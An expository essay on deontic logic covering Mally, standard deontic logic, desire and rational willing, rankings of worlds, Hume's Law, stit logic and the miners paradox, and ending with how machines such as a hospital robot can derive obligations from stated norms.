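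Meheus and colleagues reply that a conjunction is the wrong translation, because you have to notify people only if you are going to visit them. They contrast this with a case where your two children marry on the same day in different parts of the country. You ought to attend each wedding and buy each child a present, and you should still buy both presents even though you can attend only one wedding. This is a good reply, but it requires someone to work out how the parts of each duty depend on one another before using the logic. That fits poorly with their wish to take premises at face value and leave the analysis to the logic.

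### Implication that depends on all the norms

In SDL, if Op implies Oq, no further fact or norm can undo the inference. In the systems with default rules, we can't be sure that a duty holds until we know all the relevant norms, facts and priorities. Someone who has read half of a legal code may draw a wrong conclusion from a rule because the other half contains an exception.

This reasoning isn't arbitrary, because once the facts, rules and priorities are fixed, Horty's definitions determine the proper scenarios as strictly as the axioms of SDL determine its theorems. Whether a duty holds therefore still follows by rule, but from the whole body of norms and facts rather than from another duty alone.

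Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of "ought" sentences alone could capture such reasoning, or whether we would also need the imperatives behind them. A small change to your promises suggests we need the imperatives. On Horty's more permissive approach, your promise to meet Ann implies that you ought to meet her or pay her ten dollars. You also ought not to meet her, because of your promise to Ben, but it doesn't follow that you ought to pay her. Suppose you had separately promised Ann to meet her or pay her ten dollars. That promise is compatible with the one to Ben, so some proper scenario contains both, and in it you pay her.

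In both versions, you ought to meet Ann, you ought not to meet her, and you ought to meet her or pay her ten dollars. The obligation to pay her holds only in the second version, and we can't tell from the three "ought" sentences alone which version we are in.

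## Can the laws of "ought" be stated without reference to desire?

In every system so far, some obligations come from outside the logic: from promises, a legal code or a ranking of worlds. People make promises and pass laws because they want things, and "better" can sound like another word for "preferred". Someone who says that a logic of "ought" doesn't depend on desire could be making any of three claims:

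- The laws contain no symbol for wanting.
- We can explain what the symbols mean without mentioning what anyone wants.
- What people ought to do doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

The laws of standard deontic logic (SDL) can be stated without mentioning desire, since they contain only sentence letters, connectives and O. But this shows little, because we can still read Op as "I want p". Lokhorst and Goble explain that Mally read his formula !A both as "A ought to be" and as "I want it to be the case that A". Similarly, someone who says "I ought to be rich and famous" may mean only that they want to be. If desire obeyed all the same laws as duty, the laws would not be specifically about duty.

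### Willing and wishing

Mally thought that his laws held for willing but not for wishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this distinction to Bolzano and Meinong and describes two ways in which willing and wishing differ.

Willing, unlike wishing, extends to consequences, so someone who wills to have a tooth out also wills the sore jaw that comes with it. The two also differ in how they combine. You can wish to spend August in Norway and also wish to spend it in Greece, without wishing to do both in the same August. But if you will two things, Mally held, you will them together. He concluded that there could be a logic of correct willing, as strict as the logic of correct judgement, but no logic of wishing.

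The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mally used "correct willing" to mean willing what one ought to will, and people's actual wills are less orderly. He also wrote that one of two incompatible wishes must give way "if one wants to wish rationally". That sounds like a law of correct wishing, and he had said there could be no such law.

Medieval philosophers had already found cases where someone wills one thing without willing what it implies. Langton's man wills to visit his sick father without willing him to be sick. Hilpinen and McNamara give an earlier example from Peter of Poitiers (1130–1205). Nobody can repent of a sin without being guilty of one, but a sinner who wills to repent does not therefore will to be guilty. Duties with different grounds, such as your promises to Ann and Ben, also don't readily combine into a single duty. So the laws that fail for wishing can fail for willing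 and for "ought" too.

A better distinction is between wanting something in one respect and wanting it all things considered. *Boulesic Logic, Deontic Logic and the Structure of a Perfectly Rational Will* (Rönnedal, 2020) develops a logic of the second kind. A student may want to study because she wants to pass an exam, even if she doesn't want to study for its own sake. Similarly, the patient may dislike the sore jaw but still want, all things considered, the extraction and the soreness that comes with it.

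Rönnedal's logic has an operator for "x wants it to be the case that", but almost nothing of interest follows from what x wants unless x is perfectly rational. In some of the systems, perfectly rational people never want both p and not-p, want only what is possible, and want whatever is necessary for what they want. Rönnedal uses "rational" to mean consistent, which is different from prudent. It might be prudent to accept ten million pounds to believe a contradiction and want it to be true, but you would then no longer be perfectly rational in this sense.

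Desire can therefore have a logic much like that of duty, which refutes Mally's claim that only willing can have one. But this logic describes how our wants must fit together for us to be rational, rather than what we in fact want. That requirement is itself a kind of "ought", so basing the laws of duty on the laws of rational desire would replace one set of requirements with another.

### Logics of wishes and preferences

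Menger had already tried to build a logic of wishes and commands in the 1939 paper that refuted Mally. He thought this logic needed a third truth value besides true and false. Hofstadter and McKinsey, who were working on commands at the same time, disagreed. In a note to *On the Logic of Imperatives*, they argued that it was enough to classify commands as analytic (roughly, logic guarantees they will be satisfied), contradictory (nobody could satisfy them) or synthetic (all the rest).

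Menger defined "I command p" as "unless p, something unpleasant will happen", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic*. With u for the unpleasant event, this is:

Cp ↔ (¬p → u)

This resembles Anderson's later definition of obligation in terms of a sanction, but it mentions something that people dislike. Mally's problem also returns if the arrow is a material conditional. ¬p → u is then true whenever p is true, so everything that happens has been commanded. If the unpleasant event u occurs, then everything has been commanded, whether it happens or not. A logic of wishes and commands therefore needs a stronger "if", as a logic of duty does.

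Later logicians worked on preference, which compares two things instead of concerning just one. They soon disagreed about its laws, especially those for "or". For example, if you prefer tea to water and coffee to water, whether you prefer "tea or coffee" to water may depend on which of the two you would get. Bengt Hansson (1968), in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, found the consequences of several proposed laws about "or" too peculiar to be true of preference, except perhaps in very restricted contexts.

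### What makes one world better than another?

Many of the systems in earlier sections rank possible worlds and count something as obligatory if it is true in all the best ones. The mathematics requires only a ranking, whatever its source. Suppose you have borrowed a car, and there are three possible outcomes. The table ranks them in three ways, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome | By the loan agreement | By the lender's preferences | By your preferences |
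|---|---|---|---|
| You return the car fully charged | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| You return it without charging it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| You keep it | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under the ranking based on the agreement, you ought to return the car, and charging it is optional. Under the lender's preferences, you ought to return it and charge it, and under your own preferences, you ought to keep it. All three rankings obey every law of SDL, so the laws don't determine which one represents your duties, just as they didn't determine what Kanger's constant d stood for.

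This supports the claim that we can interpret the symbols without mentioning desire. We can construct the first ranking using only the terms of the agreement and a way to check which outcomes violate them. Desire may explain why people made the agreement, but it isn't part of what "better" means here. Similarly, a statute can remain in force after everyone who voted for it has died or changed their mind.

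A ranking based on rules may leave some worlds uncompared. Suppose one world is at least as good as another if it breaks no rule that the other keeps. If meeting Ann breaks your promise to Ben, and not meeting her breaks your promise to Ann, then neither world is at least as good as the other. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* distinguishes two meanings of "best". If a best world must be at least as good as all others, then no world is best, and everything is trivially obligatory. If a world is best when no other world is better, then both are best, and you have no duty to meet Ann and no duty to stay away.

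Rankings by value face a different problem, because the best act may go beyond duty. Mally's teacher Meinong separated meritorious acts from obligatory ones. On Hilpinen and McNamara's reconstruction, a reward goes with doing a meritorious act and a sanction with omitting an obligatory one. Meinong understood rewards and sanctions as positive and negative feelings of value, which brings something close to desire into the meaning of "obligatory". But the Islamic philosopher Abd al-Jabbār (935–1025) had drawn nearly the same distinctions by asking who deserves praise or blame, and a person can deserve blame even if nobody feels any.

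We may also let wishes into the logic of "ought" without noticing, as the title of Sven Ove Hansson's *Ideal Worlds — Wishful Thinking in Deontic Logic* (2006) suggests. Hansson objects to equating our obligations with what we would do in an ideal world. No driver runs a red light in such a world, but a parent who relied on this when letting a child cross the road would be acting irresponsibly.

### How the ranking affects the laws

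In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Hansson ranks acts instead of whole worlds. An act can be better than an obligatory act, or just as good, without being obligatory itself. Returning a borrowed car washed and with a full tank is better than just returning it, but you don't have to wash it or fill the tank. And if you ought to visit your sick aunt, it would be equally good to visit her and enter her flat left foot first, but you have no duty to enter that way.

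Hansson's rule that anything worse than something forbidden is also forbidden avoids both problems. Stated for obligations, it compares failures. If you ought to do p, and failing to do q would be no better than failing to do p, then you ought to do q:

(Op & (¬p ≥ ¬q)) → Oq

Here ≥ means "is at least as good as". The rule doesn't require you to wash the car. You can fail to return it washed by returning it dirty, which is usually better than not returning it.

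Hansson then proves which features of the ranking produce which laws of obligation. The table gives four of his results, for rankings that compare every pair of acts and are transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c).

| Condition on the ranking | Law of obligation |
|---|---|
| "p or q" is never better than both p and q | (Op & Oq) → O(p & q) |
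| "p or q" is never worse than both p and q | O(p & q) → (Op ∨ Oq) |
| "p and q" is never better than both p and q | (Op & Oq) → O(p ∨ q) |
| If q implies p, p is at least as good as q | If p implies q, then Op → Oq (Inheritance) |

If a ranking meets the condition, the law holds for every notion of obligation that follows Hansson's rule; otherwise, it fails for at least one of them.

To prove that duties combine, suppose you ought to do p and ought to do q. Not doing both p and q is equivalent to "not-p or not-q", which by the condition is no better than at least one of not-p and not-q. Each of those is a failure to do something you ought to do, so by Hansson's rule you ought to do both.

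The other conditions are easier to judge than the laws. The third, for instance, implies that feeding both your children cannot be both better than feeding the elder and better than feeding the younger. That is false if feeding just one child may leave the other hungry. Hansson accordingly finds it strange to say that if you have a duty to feed each child, you also have a duty to feed one *or* the other.

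The condition for Inheritance is also hard to accept. Eating a good meal implies eating, so eating would have to be at least as good as eating a good meal. This makes sense if we judge each act by the best possible outcome in which it occurs, since the best way of eating may be to eat well. Hansson shows that judging acts this way effectively leads to the laws of SDL. But someone who made decisions this way would be extremely willing to take risks.

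Judging acts by their worst outcomes is no better. It makes you indifferent between a worthless piece of paper and one of the only two tickets in a lottery for a million. It also reverses Inheritance, so if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it and rob the post office, and even contradictions become obligatory.

SDL's law against conflicts doesn't correspond to any reasonable condition on the ranking. Suppose p is at least as good as not-p, and we forbid everything no better than p. Then p is forbidden, because it's no better than itself, and not-p is forbidden too. This standard satisfies Hansson's rule but leaves no permissible choice. Whether duties conflict therefore depends partly on how demanding our standard is, which the ranking doesn't determine.

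So the laws don't mention desire, but whether they are reasonable depends on how we compare acts. A law that is reasonable for one kind of comparison can be absurd for another, whether the comparison expresses someone's preferences or the value of the acts.

### Duties that depend on ends

Some uses of "ought" mention desire explicitly, as in "if you want to catch the train, you ought to leave now". In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant called such requirements *hypothetical imperatives*, because they require an action as a means to some end. A *categorical imperative* applies whatever ends we have. An if-clause doesn't by itself make a requirement hypothetical. "If you borrowed the car, you ought to return it" is categorical in Kant's sense, because the condition is about what you did, not what you want.

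Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, insofar as reason governs their actions. The qualification about reason is important because people often want to be fit but don't want to exercise. Rönnedal proves several versions of Kant's principle as theorems about perfectly rational people.

It is harder to say what follows for someone who merely has the end. Suppose a burglar wants to open a safe, and the only way is to drill through the lock. Let w stand for "the burglar wants to open the safe" and m for "the burglar drills". There are two ways to write the requirement:

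- **Narrow scope:** w → Om. If the burglar wants to open the safe, the burglar ought to drill.
- **Wide scope:** O(w → m). It ought to be that if the burglar wants to open the safe, the burglar drills.

On the narrow reading, the burglar ought to drill simply because they want to open the safe. The wide reading doesn't imply this, because the burglar can also meet the requirement by giving up the plan. John Broome has defended wide-scope readings of requirements like this, and Hilpinen and McNamara quote one of his examples, about belief. Rationality presumably requires that if you believe the world was made in six days, you believe it was made in less than a week. It doesn't follow that you ought to believe it was made in less than a week, because that belief is false.

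In SDL, the wide reading has a weakness familiar from Chisholm's paradox. If the burglar ought not to want to open the safe, then O(w → m) and O(w → ¬m) are both trivially true. We can avoid this by reading O as "rationality requires", as in Broome's example, because rationality in the sense of consistency doesn't forbid wanting to open safes. But then O no longer expresses what the burglar ought to do all things considered.

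The wide reading has another problem if the burglar can't stop wanting to open the safe. In logics where whatever is settled is obligatory, Ow (the burglar ought to want to open the safe) is then true, so by Distribution the burglar ought to drill, which the wide reading was meant to avoid.

Even so, the wide reading helps to show where desire enters. The requirement to take the means or give up the end applies to everyone, including people who don't want to meet it. A person's desires only determine which ways of meeting it remain. On this reading, a hypothetical imperative rests on a requirement that doesn't depend on having any particular end.

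Philippa Foot questioned whether moral duties are any more independent of desire than the rules of etiquette. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she gave the example of the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule still applies to people who find it silly, but few philosophers would say that these people have a reason to obey it or that they are irrational if they don't. Morality also applies to people who don't care about it, and Foot argued that this alone doesn't show that they have a reason to be moral.

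Foot distinguishes having a duty from having a reason to fulfil it. An agreement may oblige you to return someone's car whether or not you want to, but in her view your reasons to return it depend on what you care about. Kant would reply that moral requirements, unlike etiquette, give reasons to every rational being. Foot later gave up the view that moral reasons depend on desires, but the example still shows that a rule can apply to people regardless of their desires without obviously giving them a reason to act. Deontic logic doesn't settle this disagreement, because its laws concern what follows from duties, not why anyone should care about them.

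### Where do the first obligations come from?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers now use the name *Hume's Law* for the claim that purely descriptive premises never imply a normative conclusion. If it is correct, it applies to facts about desire too, so "Everyone wants the bridge repaired" would not by itself imply that anyone ought to repair it.

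In 1960, Arthur Prior published an argument that seems to refute Hume's Law using only elementary logic. Let p be any factual sentence and Oq any obligation. From p we can infer "p or it ought to be that q" (p ∨ Oq). Is this sentence descriptive or normative?

- If it is normative, we have inferred a normative sentence from the fact that p.
- If it is descriptive, we can use it as a premise together with ¬p, which is also descriptive. These two premises imply Oq.

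Either way, descriptive sentences would imply a normative one. Nobody could use this argument to discover a duty, because in the first case q could be anything, and in the second we would already have to know Oq to know that p ∨ Oq is true and p is false. But Hume's Law is about what follows, whether or not the inference is useful, so its defenders have to state it more carefully.

In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), Gerhard Schurz counts an inference from "is" to "ought" as significant only if the content of the obligation matters. He proved that when descriptive premises imply a conclusion containing "ought", the argument stays valid if we replace the sentence letters governed by O with any others. For example, p implies p ∨ Oq, but it equally implies p ∨ O¬q, so p doesn't establish anything in particular about whether q is obligatory.

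Schurz's theorem holds for logics that have no *bridge principles*, meaning basic laws in which the same letter appears both inside and outside the scope of O. SDL has none, but the reduction of "ought" to "necessarily" has some, such as □p → Op (whatever is necessary is obligatory). In that logic we can infer Op from □p, and the inference may become invalid if we replace the p in Op with another sentence. A logician who accepts the reduction therefore allows some facts to imply obligations.

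Greg Restall and Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Implication* instead compares Hume's Law with less controversial claims, such as Bertrand Russell's remark that particular facts alone never imply a general one. However many black ravens we have seen, there could be another raven that is white. That raven would make "all ravens are black" false but leave our reports about the others true.

For "ought", we change which worlds are acceptable instead of adding a raven. We call a sentence descriptive if no such change can make it false when it is true, and normative if, whenever it is true, some such change would make it false. Descriptive sentences that can all be true together imply no normative sentence.

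1. If the normative sentence is false in these circumstances, the descriptive sentences don't imply it.
2. If it is true, we can make it false by changing which worlds are acceptable.
3. The descriptive sentences remain true after this change, so again they don't imply it.

Prior's sentence p ∨ Oq is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions. Changing the acceptable worlds can make it false if p is false and Oq is true, but not if p is true. Prior's argument assumed that every sentence is either descriptive or normative. *Barriers to Consequence* extends this treatment to formal deontic logic. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell derives a precise version of the law from a general theorem that also covers several other barriers.

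These theorems show that logic alone doesn't connect obligations to desire, not that the two are independent. Someone may consistently add the premise that we ought to do whatever would satisfy the most desires, and then facts about desire will have consequences for duty. Whether to accept that premise is a question for ethics. In the theorems, words such as "promise" also have no logical connection with "ought". A philosopher who thinks that promising to do something *means* placing oneself under an obligation can accept the theorems and still infer a duty from the fact that somebody made a promise.

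Even without any premises about what is right, there may be requirements on how our judgements, wants and actions fit together. Harry Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996) develops a theory of such requirements. According to its axioms, we ought to practise what we preach, make similar judgements about similar cases, be consistent, and take the means necessary for our ends.

Gensler mostly states these as rules against combinations. The rule "If you think you ought to do something, do it" would require someone who thinks they ought to murder to do so. Gensler's version forbids only the combination of thinking you ought to do something and not doing it, so the would-be murderer can comply by changing their mind. Like Broome's wide-scope requirement, it leaves open which part of the combination to give up. The rule about means and ends refers to people's desires but doesn't require them to have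 any particular desire.

The rule about similar cases requires us to describe an act without using names, words like "I", or evaluative words like "wrong". This excludes the judgement that stealing is permissible only when *I* do it. It doesn't exclude every objectionable judgement, because "done by a left-handed person" is also an allowed description. People can think that the left-handed ought to serve everyone else without breaking any of Gensler's rules, if they would willingly serve were they to turn out to be left-handed themselves.

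## Is what ought to be the same as what an agent ought to do?

Gensler's rules are about what people ought to do, but the O of standard deontic logic (SDL) can go in front of any sentence, whether or not the sentence mentions a person. The simplest way to bring in an agent is to mention one in the sentence that follows O. On this proposal, Jane ought to light the candle if and only if it ought to be that Jane lights the candle. Philosophers call this the *Meinong-Chisholm reduction* because it reduces what somebody ought to do to two ideas, what ought to be and what somebody does.

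### An operator for agency

Let Jp mean "Jane brings it about that p", and let c stand for "the candle is lit".

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Jane ought to light the candle | OJc |
| Jane ought not to light the candle | O¬Jc |
| Jane ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit | OJ¬c |
| Jane may light the candle | ¬O¬Jc |
| Jane need not light the candle | ¬OJc |

Without J, we would have to write both a duty not to light the candle and a duty to keep it unlit as O¬c.

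Nearly all logics of agency accept Jp → p, since whatever someone has brought about is so. By Inheritance, OJp then implies Op. But Op doesn't imply OJp, because dealing with the candle may be someone else's job.

For any proposition p, Jane either brings it about that p, brings it about that not-p, or does neither. A code that permits at least one of these options can permit seven different combinations of them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative positions. In one such position, a judge may allow an appeal or dismiss it, but must not leave it undecided.

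An old objection to reducing what an agent ought to do to what ought to be concerns actions that involve two people. Suppose Fred ought to dance with Ginger. Then it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger, which is the same state of affairs as Ginger dancing with Fred. If the reduction holds, Ginger ought to dance with Fred, though she may have promised him nothing. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, replies by distinguishing the fact that the two dance together from Fred's seeing to it that they do and from Ginger's seeing to it. Ginger need not have an obligation to see to it just because Fred does.

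### Choices as sets of futures

To test the reduction, we need an account of what it is to bring something about. For this, Horty used *stit* (short for "sees to it that") logic, which Nuel Belnap and others developed from Arthur Prior's work on the logic of time.

We can picture the possible courses of the world as a tree that grows upwards. Each point is a *moment*, the state of the whole world at an instant. Only one path leads down from a moment, because the past is fixed, but the path upwards may fork, because more than one future is possible. A *history* is a complete path through the tree. In one example, four histories pass through the moment when Jane must either strike a match or walk away.

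| History | Jane's choice | What happens to the candle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strike a match | Jane lights it |
| 2 | strike a match | Jane lights it |
| 3 | walk away | someone else lights it |
| 4 | walk away | it stays unlit |

A choice is a set of histories. Striking the match is {1, 2} and walking away is {3, 4}. By choosing, Jane rules out the histories in the other set, but she doesn't determine which history in her own set will happen.

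Jane *sees to it that* p if p is true in every history in the set she chooses. In History 1 she therefore sees to it that the candle is lit. In History 3 the candle is also lit, but she doesn't see to it, because it might have stayed unlit after she walked away. She can't see to it that the candle stays unlit, because neither choice guarantees that.

By this definition, Jane also sees to it that the sun rises. The usual fix is to require that p not already be settled. In an essay adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul McNamara objects that nothing inevitable could then be anyone's doing, a conclusion many philosophers of free will reject. He also describes an assassin who shoots someone when a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. The wind doesn't blow and the victim dies, but none of the assassin's choices guaranteed the death, so by the definition the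 assassin didn't see to it. Stit logic is therefore better at describing what a choice guarantees than at describing what we blame people for.

We can now give each history a number that measures how good it is. It ought to be that p if p is true in all the best histories still open, and under this definition O satisfies all the laws of SDL.

With this O, the reduction gives sensible results in some cases. *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, has the example of Albert, who is competing for a medal. A history where he wins is worth 8, one where he performs well without winning is worth 5, and one where he makes less effort is worth 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, but it isn't true that he ought to see to it that he wins, because he can't guarantee a win. He ought to see to it that he performs well.

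### The gambler

Horty's own example is meant to refute the reduction. You have 5 dollars, which you can keep or gamble, and only money matters.

| Your choice | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
| gamble | you win | 10 |
| gamble | you lose | 0 |
| keep the money | you still have it | 5 |

In the best history, you gamble and win. Choosing to gamble guarantees that you gamble, so it ought to be that you see to it that you gamble. By the reduction, you ought to gamble. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, calls it "doubly strange" that this follows whatever the odds are. It would follow even if your chance of winning were one in a million.

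Horty therefore compares choices instead of histories. One choice *dominates* another if its result is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some. Roughly, you ought to see to it that p if every choice that doesn't guarantee p is dominated by one that does. Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, because you might win or lose if you gamble. So you have no duty either way.

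With different numbers, there is also a case where you ought to do something although it isn't true that it ought to be that you do it. Suppose you have 10 dollars, and gambling will leave you with either 10 or nothing. Keeping the money dominates gambling, so you ought to keep it. But in one of the best histories you gamble and end up with 10, so it isn't true that it ought to be that you keep it. On Horty's account, then, neither "ought" implies the other, even though each obeys the laws of SDL.

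Critics have questioned whether the gambling case refutes the reduction. Bartha notes that if the bookmaker's money counts too, all the histories are equally good. A different example, such as research that might lead to cheap energy or to a nuclear disaster, easily avoids this problem.

A more serious objection, from Sven Danielsson, is that similar problems arise where no agent is involved. We can illustrate this with a storm. If it passes north of some fields, it will either water them perfectly or flood them, and if it passes south, they will get a little rain. The storm passes north in the best history, but it sounds wrong to say that it ought to. That suggests the problem comes from looking only at the best histories, not from inferring what someone ought to do from what ought to be.

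McNamara asked whether the argument works for other accounts of O, as did Broersen and van der Torre (2003) in *John Horty, Agency and Deontic Logic*. It doesn't seem to work if O compares expected values. With a 40% chance of winning, gambling has an expected value of 4 and keeping the money has a value of 5. It then ought to be that you keep the money, and the reduction correctly implies that you ought to keep it. Given Horty's case, we can't accept both the reduction and the best-histories account of O, but we could reject either one.

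### Ten miners and two shafts

Dominance also leaves out what people know. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and we have enough sandbags to block only one.

| Action | Miners saved if they are in A | Miners saved if they are in B |
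|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Almost everyone agrees that we ought to block neither shaft, but Horty's account doesn't give this result. The miners are already in one of the shafts, so their position is the same in every open history. If they are in A, blocking A dominates the other choices, so we ought to block A, but this doesn't help us if we don't know where they are. If we instead treat their position as an unknown circumstance, no choice dominates any other.

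The case also leads to a paradox:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in A or in B.
5. So we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

Line 5 follows from lines 2 to 4 and contradicts line 1.

*Objectivists* reject line 1 because they think we ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known or unknown, which is to block the shaft the miners are in. But this "ought" is useless to people deciding what to do. *Subjectivists* think we ought to do what is best in light of what we know, so they reject lines 2 and 3 and accept only that if we *know* the miners are in A, we ought to block A. This makes advice hard to understand. Someone who knows where the miners are might tell us, "No, you ought to block A," which would be false if "ought" depended only on what *we* know.

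We might say that "ought" has both meanings. But then the adviser isn't disagreeing with us, and two meanings may not be enough. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows that if we block neither shaft, a wall will collapse and all the water will go into B. This adviser's "ought" is based on more than we know but less than all the facts.

Treating lines 2 and 3 as conditional obligations doesn't solve the problem if we rank possible worlds in the usual way. Suppose a single ranking makes both lines true, and consider any of the best worlds. If the miners are in A in that world, it is also one of the best worlds where they are in A, so we block A in it. Likewise, if they are in B, we block B. So we block a shaft in all the best worlds, which means we ought to block one.

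Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the ranking of worlds itself must depend on what we know. A world where we block neither shaft can be among the best given our present information, but not given the information that the miners are in shaft A.

### What each side gives up

Kolodny and MacFarlane solve the paradox by giving up modus ponens, so "if p, then q" and p no longer guarantee q. On their account, an "ought" sentence is true or false relative to a body of information. Line 2 is true because, once we add to our information that the miners are in A, we ought to block A. But if the miners are in A and we don't know it, "the miners are in A" is true while "we ought to block A" is false relative to what we know. Modus ponens is still safe in most ordinary reasoning, because adding p to our information changes nothing when we already know it.

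Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, keeps modus ponens and gives up monotonicity, so an extra premise can invalidate an argument. In his logic, each premise adds to the information we use to evaluate later sentences. While we don't know which shaft the miners are in, it isn't the case that we ought to block shaft A. This is no longer true if we add the premise that the miners are in A.

Willer also rejects modus tollens, the inference from "if p, then q" and not-q to not-p. This seems right here. It isn't the case that we ought to block A. From this and line 2, modus tollens would let us infer that the miners are not in A, but we can't find out where they are by thinking about our duties. The original argument then fails because we can't reason by cases. We can infer a duty from each supposition about where the miners are, but we can't keep the duty once we drop the supposition.

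| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Objectivism | that we ought to block neither shaft |
| Subjectivism | the two conditionals |
| Two meanings of "ought" | that lines 1 and 5 contradict each other |
| Kolodny and MacFarlane | modus ponens |
| Willer | monotonicity, modus tollens and reasoning by cases |

Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, also gives up modus ponens, but lets "ought" sentences express ordinary propositions, which are true or false in a possible world. On this account, the context divides up the possibilities, and the available information limits how it can do so. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, describes a fairly broad consensus that the miners case doesn't force us to give up modus ponens, if we understand logical consequence correctly. Charlow rejects the rule anyway because of a different case, about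 smoking.

### Knowledge, time and other people

The miners case also raises a question about ability, because one of our options would save all ten miners but we don't know which. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) adds types of action to stit logic so that it can describe what people are able to do knowingly. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) has separate operators for what people ought to do objectively, subjectively and in light of their beliefs. Because it includes probabilities, it can explain why we ought to block neither shaft. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine.

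Time matters because some outcomes take more than one choice to bring about. When Professor Procrastinate decides whether to accept the invitation, he can't yet guarantee that he will write the review. Accepting may lead to the best review or to none, and declining leads to a weaker one by someone else, so neither choice dominates the other. But if we compare whole plans, accepting and then writing dominates everything else. Horty calls duties based on comparing plans strategic oughts. Whether Procrastinate ought to accept then depends on whether we treat his later choice as something he can decide now or can only predict.

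Other people also affect what someone ought to do. Suppose two cyclists are riding straight towards each other and will collide unless exactly one swerves. Together they can avoid a collision, so as a group they ought to see to it that exactly one swerves. But for each cyclist, whether it is better to swerve depends on what the other does, so neither has a duty to swerve or a duty to go straight on.

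The cyclists want the same thing, but people's interests can conflict. Horty gives each history one value for everyone, and Bartha objects that this can't represent cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither were selfish. He suggests letting different people and groups rank the histories differently. One choice may then be dominant by your ranking and another by your group's, so Horty's test for what you ought to do gives no single answer until we decide whose ranking to use.

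## How can a machine work out its obligations from stated norms?

A program can derive obligations from written norms in four steps:

1. People write the norms as formulas or rules.
2. Sensors and databases supply the facts.
3. A theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) or a rule engine derives what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
4. The machine chooses an action that fits the result.

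*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a design in which an ordinary planner suggests actions and a separate "ethical reasoner" checks them against the norms before the machine carries them out. The planner can work in any way, because the check applies only to the actions it suggests.

### A robot in the wrong ward

Suppose a hospital robot must stay out of a certain ward, and if it is inside, it must move slowly. It is inside. Let w stand for "the robot is in the ward" and s for "the robot moves slowly". The most direct translation into standard deontic logic (SDL) is:

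- O¬w
- w → Os
- w

A prover derives Os, the obligation to move slowly, by modus ponens. The robot ought to be outside the ward and ought to move slowly, and a programmer could reasonably combine these two obligations into an instruction to leave slowly.

We can add a rule that the robot must *not* move slowly outside the ward, because a slow robot would block the corridors. If we write this as O(¬w → ¬s), the prover combines it with O¬w and derives O¬s. This contradicts Os, so every formula follows, including one that says the robot must ram the beds. Writing the rule as ¬w → O¬s avoids the contradiction but makes the rule trivially true while the robot is inside the ward, as with Chisholm's Jones.

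The two-place operator handles all three rules. O¬w, O(s|w) and O(¬s|¬w) are all true if we rank the possibilities like this:

| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | outside, at normal speed |
| 2 | outside, slowly |
| 3 | inside, slowly |
| 4 (worst) | inside, at normal speed |

The programmer still has to choose the right query. The robot's unconditional obligations are to be outside and not to move slowly, but not moving slowly is dangerous while the robot is still among the patients. Given that it is inside, it ought to move slowly, but it also trivially ought to be inside. Input/output logic with the consistency constraint yields only the duty to move slowly and drops the duty to stay out.

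To make the robot leave as well, we need to include times in the formulas. It is settled that the robot is in the ward now, but not that it will be there in a minute. But a robot that moves slowly stays longer in a ward it should not be in. The hospital's rules don't specify whether moving slowly or leaving quickly matters more, so whoever writes the formulas has to decide.

### Acting only on proof

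In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. They reported implementing and demonstrating the approach.

One example has two surgery robots that follow ethical codes. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) rewrites it in standard deontic logic (SDL), with four codes, and translates the result into a description logic, a kind of logic for reasoning about concepts, so that existing provers can handle it. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) describes using a prover called Hyper to show that a code, when in operation, guarantees a desired outcome. Both papers show the method on an example, not on robots in use.

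Requiring proof that an action is permitted is stricter than avoiding actions that are provably forbidden. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026), a conceptual sketch, describes a similar choice of default, between accepting everything that is not forbidden and accepting only what the norms explicitly permit or require. Under the stricter default, a robot does nothing when the norms don't cover a case. A robot that requires proof of permission also does nothing when its prover runs out of time. Doing nothing is safe for a surgical robot that has not begun to cut, but much less safe halfway through an operation.

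The strict policy also fails completely if the norms contradict each other, as the robot's three rules did in SDL. Every formula is then provable, so every action is provably permitted. The designers therefore need to check that the norms are consistent before letting a robot rely on proofs.

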